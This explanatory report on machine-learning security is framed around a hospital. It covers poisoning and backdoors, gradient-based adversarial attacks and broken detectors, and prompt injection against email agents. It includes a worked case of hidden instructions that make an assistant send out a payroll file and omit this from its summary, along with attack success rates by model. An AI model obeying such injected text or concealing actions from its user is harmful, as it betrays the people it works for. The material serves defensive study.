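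*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined similar triggers in more detail. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did next. Switching off certain other features suppressed the backdoor. These experiments used known triggers, whereas a hospital that suspected its model had a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

### Training a model that withstands poison

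Robust training aims to make the model give the right answer even if some poisoned examples stay in the data. One method ignores the examples with the largest errors during training. Differential privacy can also limit the effect of a few examples, and neither method requires anyone to identify the poisoned ones.

Some defences come with a proof of robustness. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote among them. A formula assigns each image to a part based only on its contents, so an attacker who adds one image can't move any of the others.

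Suppose the hospital uses 250 parts. For one patient's scan, 170 classifiers vote "pneumonia", 50 vote "clear" and 30 vote "unreadable". One poisoned image affects only one part, so at worst it moves one vote from "pneumonia" to "clear", which reduces the lead of 120 by two. After 59 poisoned images the vote could be 111 to 109, and after 60 it could be a tie.

Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed list. If that is "pneumonia", the prediction survives 60 added or deleted images, and if it is "clear", the prediction survives 59. In symbols, the number is

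⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner, n₂ is the number for the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up comes first in the list and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may land in another. The prediction would therefore survive 29 or 30 altered images.

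*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors that depend on poisoned training data. The guarantee doesn't show that "pneumonia" is the correct diagnosis, and it doesn't protect against someone who alters the training code for all 250 classifiers.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. The table's last column gives the number of added or deleted images at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

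| Training images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

The method works well for handwritten digits, which a classifier can learn from a few examples. Splitting the photographs into 250 parts leaves only 200 images for each classifier. The individual classifiers were right only 35% of the time on average, so few votes were as decisive as 170 to 50. Nine changes is also a small number compared with the 500 images an attacker would control with 1% of that dataset.

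Rare cases are a particular problem. If the hospital has 12 scans of an unusual form of pneumonia, at least 238 of the 250 classifiers will have been trained on none of them and will probably outvote the others.

The results are much better if the hospital trusts the images and doubts only the labels, as it might after hiring an outside labelling company. Each classifier can then learn general visual features from all the images and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the photographs was 89.02%, and the classifications of half the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

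Later researchers improved the method, for instance in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which uses each example to train several classifiers. A dramatic improvement may not be possible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with the most data-efficient classifiers is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

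### Voting on words

Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models, even if they all agree. In the experiments described earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, find that splitting the data adds little computation to training, since each model sees only its own part. Most of the extra computation comes afterwards, because every model has to process every query. Each model also learns from much less data, which would seriously handicap a language model trained from scratch. Ghitu and Wicker's experiments concern later stages such as fine-tuning.

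Text also complicates the guarantee because a language model generates each word partly from the words before it, so a change to one word can affect everything that follows. Many changes to the output are also harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means an attacker can't change the output at all, from validity, which means the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output.

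Suppose 100 models vote on the next word of an X-ray report. Sixty choose "pneumonia", 35 choose "consolidation" (a radiologist's term for fluid-filled lung tissue), and five choose "normal". An attacker who can change 13 votes can make "consolidation" win, but most doctors would still look for pneumonia. To make "normal" win, which is the dangerous error, the attacker has to change 29 votes, taking 27 from "pneumonia" and two from "consolidation". The guarantee against that error therefore covers more than twice as many changed votes.

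Ghitu and Wicker used this approach to certify an agent's choice of actions against attackers who could alter up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting reduced their success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduced the computing resources needed but weakened the guarantee.

### False medical facts

Some poisoned data consists of false statements in ordinary prose, with no trigger to find. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset for language models. Even a small amount resulted in models that could endanger patients, according to a US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

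A developer can't count on finding every false statement in a collection of web text, but software can check what the model writes. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a news account of the study, describes doing this with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between concepts, such as a link from a drug to a disease it treats. If the model recommends a drug for a disease and the graph has no such link, the software can flag the sentence for a doctor. The check doesn't depend on the model's training data, so poisoning that data doesn't affect it.

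This suits a chatbot that answers general medical questions, if somebody keeps the graph up to date with new treatments. It would help the hospital less with X-ray reports. The graph contains facts about diseases and drugs but not about a particular patient's lungs, so the check would miss a backdoor that made the model leave pneumonia out of a report.

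## Adversarial examples and the limits of robust classifiers

Even a classifier trained on clean, correctly labelled scans is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Researchers understand fairly well how attackers make these examples and have developed a few defences that partly work, but the best classifiers still misclassify many altered images.

### Why small changes add up

Consider a very simple X-ray classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

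score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

A higher score means pneumonia is more likely. Image classifiers often take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so they have 150,528 inputs. Each input lies between 0 and 1, and adjacent grey levels in an ordinary image file differ by 1/255.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative weight. All the changes then push the score the same way, and together they shift it by

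ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If ε is 8/255, or eight grey levels, and the weights average 0.001 in absolute value, the shift is 8/255 × 150,528 × 0.001, or about 4.7. (The real shift is a little smaller, because a pixel that is already black can't get any darker.)

Many classifiers turn a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A result of "pneumonia, 93%" corresponds to a score of about 2.6. The attack lowers the score to about −2.1, which changes the result to "pneumonia, 11%".

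Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. If all the weights have the same absolute value, random changes of eight grey levels typically shift the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than the attack. A classifier that works well on images from a grainy scanner can therefore still fail on a scan that somebody altered on purpose.

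For small changes to an image, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The weights are its slopes, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, and anyone who has the network's parameters can calculate them. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that models rely on features that people don't use. For example, a faint texture might happen to accompany pneumonia in the training scans, and an attacker could remove it without changing anything a radiologist looks at.

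### Attacks that follow the gradient

Researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could fool linear spam filters. In 2013 two teams independently found adversarial examples for neural networks by using the gradient, which is the list of all the slopes. The fast gradient sign method, which came soon afterwards, needs only one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss that training reduces by changing the model's parameters. ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. The attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to increase the loss. On the weighted-sum classifier, this formula produces exactly the change described above.

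A single large step can miss, because the slopes of a neural network change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ; θ), y)))

The step size is α, and the function Π pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1. An attacker might take ten steps with ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead subtracts the gradient of the loss for that label.

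Vassilev and colleagues describe several extensions. Some attacks search for the smallest change that works, while others find a single noise pattern that fools a model on most images, so the attacker doesn't have to calculate a new one for each image. Researchers have also used stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames for physical attacks, which have to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attacks on other kinds of data face extra constraints. For example, an altered malicious program still has to run.

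Both formulas require the model's parameters, though an attacker without them can estimate the slopes from queries or use a substitute model.

### Detectors and defences that broke

An obvious response is to build a detector that rejects altered images before they reach the classifier. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how to get past ten such methods. A detector is usually another model with a gradient of its own, so the attacker can search for an image that fools both, for example by maximising

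L(f(x′; θ), y) − λ · D(x′)

where D(x′) is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, later work showed that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a classifier that withstands them.

Another group of defences hid the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classifying the image. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attack formulas give no direction to move in. But the classifier may be as fragile as before. Attackers soon got round the missing gradient by keeping the rounding when they calculated the classifier's output and replacing it with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. This technique broke several published defences in 2018.

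In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Designers want their defence to survive, and it is easy for them to stop looking for attacks after the first few fail.

Because of these studies, researchers now have to test new defences against adaptive attacks. They also run a standard set of attacks to compare models fairly, usually AutoAttack, which combines four methods. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool for robustness, AutoAttack's designers used it to re-test more than 50 defended models and found that the original papers had often overestimated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

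RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results for 98 defended models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Four of these models, all from published or posted papers, correctly classify fewer than 2% of the images under attack. Another model scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, but only 7.40% when testers combined one run of a gradient attack with 30 restarts of a black-box attack. When a black-box attack does better than an attack with full access to the model's parameters, the defence is probably hiding the model's gradient.

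According to the RobustBench leaderboard's FAQ, adaptive tests are valuable but very time-consuming, and cannot be standardised. A buyer who wants one therefore has to pay a skilled person to study the particular model.

Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training fits the model to attacked images instead of the original ones. The ordinary training objective was to minimise the average loss. The new objective is

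minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

where the maximum is over all changes δ that alter no input by more than ε. The developer can't calculate the maximum exactly, so each training step begins with an attack on the current model:

1. Take a batch of scans and run projected gradient descent on each one.
2. Keep the correct labels, so that an altered pneumonia scan still counts as pneumonia.
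3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered scans.

Training against a ten-step attack requires about eleven gradient calculations for every one in ordinary training, so it takes roughly eleven times as long. Training against stronger attacks generally produces more resistant models.

The table shows the best results on three standard collections of photographs. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The first two rows come from RobustBench's lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as of April 2026. The ImageNet row and the last column come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

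| Collection | Largest change per input | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Adversarial training clearly improves robustness. An undefended model on the CIFAR-10 list classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The best robust model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, and these are very easy to classify compared with medical images.

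The ImageNet figure is probably a little too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone. The model uses a method called MeanSparse, and attacks adapted to that method lowered robust accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets by 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points. But the leaderboard covers only contributed models, so a better one may exist.

Readers cannot easily tell from the CIFAR-10 list alone how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The leading robust model is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on these images than the undefended model on the list. However, the robust model is a much larger network, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. It makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifier.

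Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same design, which better isolates the effect of the training. Where an exact match was available, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The accuracy figures for ordinary models came from published papers and software libraries that used different training methods, so the gaps are approximate.

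Progress in robust accuracy has slowed. On CIFAR-10, a well-known model from 2018 scores 44.04%, the record in 2020 was 65.87%, and the present leader dates from 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), by the leading model's developers, examines how robustness grows with larger models and more data. It predicts that robustness will rise slowly and then level off at about 90%.

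They also showed people some of the attacked images that fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Some of the images had changed so much that the original label no longer applied. A change of eight grey levels can be enough to do this in a tiny photograph, so part of the shortfall in accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be due to the test rather than the models, although 73.71% is still far below 90%.

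Training a model against one kind of change to its inputs doesn't protect it against every other kind. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 defended models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Against the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. A supplier who reports robust accuracy should therefore state which changes the attacker could make.

### Randomised smoothing

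Testing a classifier against known attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, since someone may find a better attack. Randomised smoothing gives a certified defence, meaning that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the prediction.

The hospital would make many copies of a scan, add different random noise to each, classify them all, and use the most common label as the answer. This works because a slightly altered scan produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies as the original, so an attacker who makes a small alteration can change the label counts only a little.

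The guarantee limits the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B is the probability of the next one, the label can't change within a radius of

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

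Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels the noisy copies "pneumonia" with probability 0.9 and "clear" with probability 0.1. The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. In the worst case, a change of size 0.32 would lower the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.9 to 0.74, and a change of 0.64 would lower it to 0.5, a tie with "clear".

A radius of 0.64 is small for a full-sized image. Spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, it allows each to change by 0.64 / √150,528, or about 0.0017. That is 0.42 of a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The attack that altered every input by eight grey levels has a total size of about 12.2, or 19 times the radius. The guarantee is more useful against local changes. For example, it would cover a change of about eight grey levels to any 400 inputs.

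The hospital could add more noise to get a larger radius, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 already amounts to about 127 grey levels, half the range from black to white, and would make faint signs of pneumonia hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that helps keep accuracy high by removing the noise with a separate model before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the hospital would have to estimate it from a sample. Classifying 100,000 noisy copies at two milliseconds each would take over three minutes per scan. Even if all 100,000 were classified as "pneumonia", the hospital could be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which would give a radius of about 1.9, or 1.25 grey levels per input. For faint noise over a whole X-ray, then, smoothing's proof covers only changes much smaller than those an attacker would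 make.

### Formal verification

Formal verification also seeks a proof of robustness, but it analyses the network's calculations instead of sampling. A program takes one image and a limit ε on how much the image may change, then tries to show that no change within that limit gives a different label.

The difficulty comes from the units inside the network. A common type outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has two states. If the permitted changes to the network's input could put each of n units in either state, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Thirty units give more than a billion combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex method uses a logical solver that can rule out many combinations at once, but it still works only for small networks.

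Faster methods calculate a range for every unit and carry the ranges from layer to layer, but lose some precision. Suppose two units both pass on the value of the same pixel, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only the ranges gives a result between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the program can't prove anything, even about a robust classifier.

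Developers can train a network so that its ranges stay narrow. RobustBench includes one example from 2020, a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255. The proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and the strongest attack on record leaves 32.64% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, an unusually exact result. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, so few people would want to use it.

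Verification has since become feasible for larger networks. Vassilev and colleagues still list the main limits of these methods as scale, the computation required and the restricted set of operations supported. Each proof also applies to only one image, so the hospital would have to run the program again for each new patient.

### What attackers do outside the laboratory

All three defences assume an attacker who makes a small, carefully calculated change. Evidence about real attacks is thin, but much of it points to cruder methods.

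One commercial product detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. It uses several models to examine an image of each page and passes uncertain cases to security analysts. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined 4,600 of these uncertain cases and found 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. According to Vassilev and colleagues' summary of the study, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image rather than using optimisation.

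This is good evidence that simple attacks happen, but it doesn't rule out gradient attacks. A successful gradient attack usually makes the model confident in the wrong answer, so the page would not reach the analysts or appear in the sample.

Several American states used ID.me, a company that checks people's identities by face recognition, to screen claims for unemployment benefits during the pandemic. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the check. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up photographs and videos of somebody else. Prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of using wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

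The 80,000 figure counts attempts the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded. Many of these attempts aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. If somebody holds up a photograph of another person, the face-matching model may correctly recognise the face. The system's mistake is accepting a photograph in place of a live person, and adversarial training doesn't correct that.

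More sophisticated attacks on commercial products are possible. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a substitute model and found a universal attack on a malware detector made by Cylance. Neither demonstration led to known attacks by criminals.

Attackers have good reason to start with simple methods. Someone who can get a fake bank page past a detector by blurring the logo gains nothing by calculating a gradient. The shortage of gradient-based attacks is therefore weak evidence that they would fail. If the detector's developers fixed this weakness, some attackers would give up and others would look for a better method.

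The cases suggest that robust accuracy at 8/255 measures only part of the problem. Cropping a web page by ten pixels moves every letter, so thousands of pixels may change from black to white, though a person sees the same page. These changes far exceed the limit that adversarial training usually assumes. Developers should also train and test on cropped, masked and blurred images.

Using a larger model helps only moderately against adversarial attacks. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested image models on crude changes such as random noise, masks and changes of style. On average, ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than models trained on much larger datasets. Adversarial fine-tuning helped with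 changes to an image's structure, but not with changes to its colours.

Trained analysts can often recognise simple attacks. But these attacks are easy enough for thousands of people to try, so any control that depends on human attention has to handle a large volume of them.

### Where the inputs come from

Managers have the most influence when they decide what a classifier is for. A hospital that uses one on images from its own scanner has few hostile inputs to worry about. An insurer that uses the same classifier on X-rays sent in by claimants may have many, because some claimants profit from a wrong answer. The insurer could reduce the risk without changing the model by requesting each X-ray directly from the hospital that took it.

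The share of hostile inputs also determines whether adversarial training is worth its cost. Let q be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, c the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, and r the robust accuracy. If an undefended model fails on every altered input, the robust model makes fewer mistakes in total only when

q > c / (c + r)

Suppose a robust model loses 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy and reads 62% of altered inputs correctly, roughly the ImageNet figures. If the ordinary model misreads every altered input, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than 12% of inputs are altered. At a hospital that processes 10,000 scans a year, of which attackers alter 20, the robust model would read about 12 of those 20 correctly but make about 850 more mistakes on ordinary patients. The hospital should keep the ordinary model and protect itself another way.

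If a successful attack does k times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the condition becomes q > c / (c + kr). When k is 10, the threshold falls to about 1.4%, and q could easily exceed that for a fraud detector or a filter for malicious files. The values of c and r may be different for X-rays than for holiday photographs, so an organisation would need to measure both on its own data before relying on this calculation.

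Managers can also limit the harm a wrong answer causes. If a hospital uses the classifier only to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, an altered scan delays a diagnosis by some hours. If the hospital sends patients home when the classifier labels their scans "clear", the same attack could be fatal.

### A second source of evidence

Two independent sensors are harder to fool than one. The hospital could compare the classifier's result with the patient's blood oxygen level, and have a radiologist read the scan at once if the result is "clear" but the oxygen level is low. A camera that measures depth would reject a photograph held up to a face recognition system, though perhaps not a good mask.

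Whether this works depends on how independent the sensors are. If the scan and the oxygen reading pass through the same server, an intruder there can alter both. Vassilev and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether combining several kinds of data makes models more resilient. Some papers report that it does, and others show successful attacks on all the inputs at once. A separate device with a fixed rule is probably safer than one model trained on both inputs, because the attacker can't use a single gradient to attack both.

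### Human review of uncertain cases

The hospital could send uncertain cases to a radiologist, as the phishing company sent them to analysts. Suppose a radiologist reads every scan that the classifier gives a 20% to 80% chance of pneumonia. In the weighted-sum example, an attack of four grey levels lowers the probability from 93% to 56%, so the radiologist sees the scan and catches the error. An attack of eight grey levels lowers it to 11%, so the radiologist doesn't see the scan. This kind of review therefore works best against weak or clumsy attacks.

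The hospital can also review a random 5% of the confident results. A single altered scan would still have a 95% chance of escaping review. But if a gang submitted 14 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be about 51%, and the hospital could then investigate the source. Random review therefore works much better against repeated fraud than against an attack on one patient.

Reviewing also takes time. In the phishing case, analysts looked at 46 uncertain pages for each adversarial one, which is about an hour and a half at two minutes a page. Some of the other pages probably needed a human decision anyway, so finding the attacks may have added little work. The hospital would also have to watch for fatigue, since a reviewer who sees 45 innocent cases in a row may approve the next one without checking it carefully.

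### Requiring an adaptive test

A hospital that writes test requirements into its purchase contract should require an adaptive test, in which the tester writes at least one attack for the model being bought and reports what they tried as well as the final percentage. A supplier who only ran AutoAttack may have a good model, but the MeanSparse results show that the score can be a few points too high, and the error was much larger for some older defences.

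The tester should not work for the team that built the defence, because designers have often missed attacks on their own work. An outside expert might need several weeks, which could cost more than a small hospital would pay for the classifier. Several hospitals using the same product could share the cost, or insist that the supplier pay for one test and show the report to all of them.

Testers should also try cropping, masking and blurring. These take an afternoon, and real attackers have already used all three.

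## Prompt injection and the permissions of language-model agents

A language-model agent can act through other software, so a doctored email that it reads can do more damage than a doctored X-ray, which can change one diagnosis. An agent's tools are the functions it may use, such as opening a file.

Suppose a manager at the hospital has an email assistant that reads her inbox, opens files on the shared drive and sends mail in her name. A stranger sends her a message that ends with an instruction for the assistant, in white text on a white background, to send the payroll file to an outside address. The manager then asks for a summary of her new mail. If the attack works, the assistant sends the file and gives her an ordinary summary that doesn't mention the file.

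In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger who knows only a hospital manager's email address can send her a message containing instructions for her AI assistant. In a direct injection, the manager herself might tell the assistant to ignore the hospital's rules and open a colleague's personnel file. Ordinary access rights deal with most direct injections, because she gains little if the assistant can open only the files that she may open herself. They help much less against the stranger, because the assistant can open any file the manager can, including the payroll file.

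The hospital can't stop strangers from sending mail to the manager, because she needs to accept mail from outsiders to do her job. It has to make the model ignore the hidden instruction, or limit what happens when the model obeys it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a website looks up patients by inserting the surname a visitor types into a command written in SQL, the usual language for databases. A visitor could type a surname followed by a command to delete every record, and the database would run both. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database treats anything sent for the blank as a value, so it never runs a surname as a command.

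Language models have no separate input for text that must not be treated as instructions. A developer's instructions, a manager's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. A developer can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are also tokens, and no separate program enforces the boundary, so the defence depends on the model's learned tendency to ignore those instructions.

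David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security staff in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) against treating prompt injection and SQL injection alike. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker doesn't have. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

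### Training the model to refuse

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by exposing them to injected instructions and rewarding them for continuing with the user's task, a form of adversarial training. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, shows that the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The lower figure matches the result for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks but only about 0.05% of direct ones.

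A success rate means little without the number of attempts, because an attacker can send more than one email. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives both. Some of the attacks in the card come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The last two rows of the table come from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

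| Model | Attempts allowed | How often the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | 94.3% |

The tests used different attacks, so small differences between rows from different testers are not meaningful, but the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is large enough to be. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A hospital that chose it to save money would get an assistant that a persistent attacker could almost always mislead. In this case, the choice of model matters more than any filter the hospital is likely to add.

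Repeated attempts help attackers less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but the actual rate is 20%. Some tasks are probably much easier to attack than others, so repetition mostly helps on the easy ones.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, also hide it from the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept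 succeeding at a steady rate, so they weren't running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants saw the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger emailing the manager has neither advantage, but can email every other employee too. If the hospital gave 2,000 employees an assistant and 0.2% of attacks succeeded, one email to each would mislead four assistants on average. The actual number could be far from four, because identical assistants may nearly all resist a given email or nearly all obey it.

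### Filters

Software outside the model can also look for attacks. Anthropic uses probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In a browsing mode and some other products, it adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

The results are good but uneven. With ten attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of 129 browser scenarios against the unprotected Opus 5, and in none with both filters on. In coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, the probes reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4 out of 40. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, the number rose from 8 to 11 with the probes on, though fewer individual attempts succeeded.

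Defences have also improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Five months later, attackers making 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Opus 5 in only one of 14 such scenarios.

Filters that search for suspicious phrases are much weaker because, as David C points out, attackers have endless ways to reword an instruction. More elaborate defences have also done poorly. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that most of the 12 published defences they tested failed against adaptive attacks, a result that SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* also cites. A claim to "stop" prompt injection should count against the supplier that makes it.

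### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich took the other approach. They assumed that the model reading the stranger's email might obey instructions in it, and designed their system, CaMeL, to make that harmless.

CaMeL builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the assistant into two models. The privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send next month's rota to Dr Bianchi, a new locum whose address is somewhere in her latest email.

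1. The privileged model reads only the manager's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, extract an address, open the rota, send the rota to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. At the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. It stores the answer as a variable, and the privileged model doesn't see the contents.
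4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address gets a tag showing that it came from an outside email.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy checks the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the action.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the payroll file, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't open or send anything. The program has no line that uses the payroll file, and nothing in the email can add one.

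The attacker can still corrupt a value. The hidden text might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Dr Bianchi's, and the program would then send the rota to the attacker. The tags exist to prevent this. If only staff may read the rota, the policy blocks the program from sending it to an address that came from an outside email and isn't on the staff list.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* did not give a full formal proof, but later researchers have checked parts of the design by computer. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that in one example, splitting the model in two is not enough without tags, because the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply that the program then sends. With the tags, the notes stay private whatever the quarantined model does, except that an attacker who can see refused requests in full,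 including their values, learns something about the notes. A hospital should therefore keep its logs of refused requests away from outsiders.

Other attacks don't require a forbidden action. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), an injection in a calendar can change the wording of an email that the agent was going to send anyway. If the manager asks for a summary of Dr Bianchi's email, CaMeL can't ensure that the summary is true. It also trusts whatever the user types, so it doesn't address direct injection.

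### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with injections planted in the data that the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that the systems provide much better security than several defences that filter or mark text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

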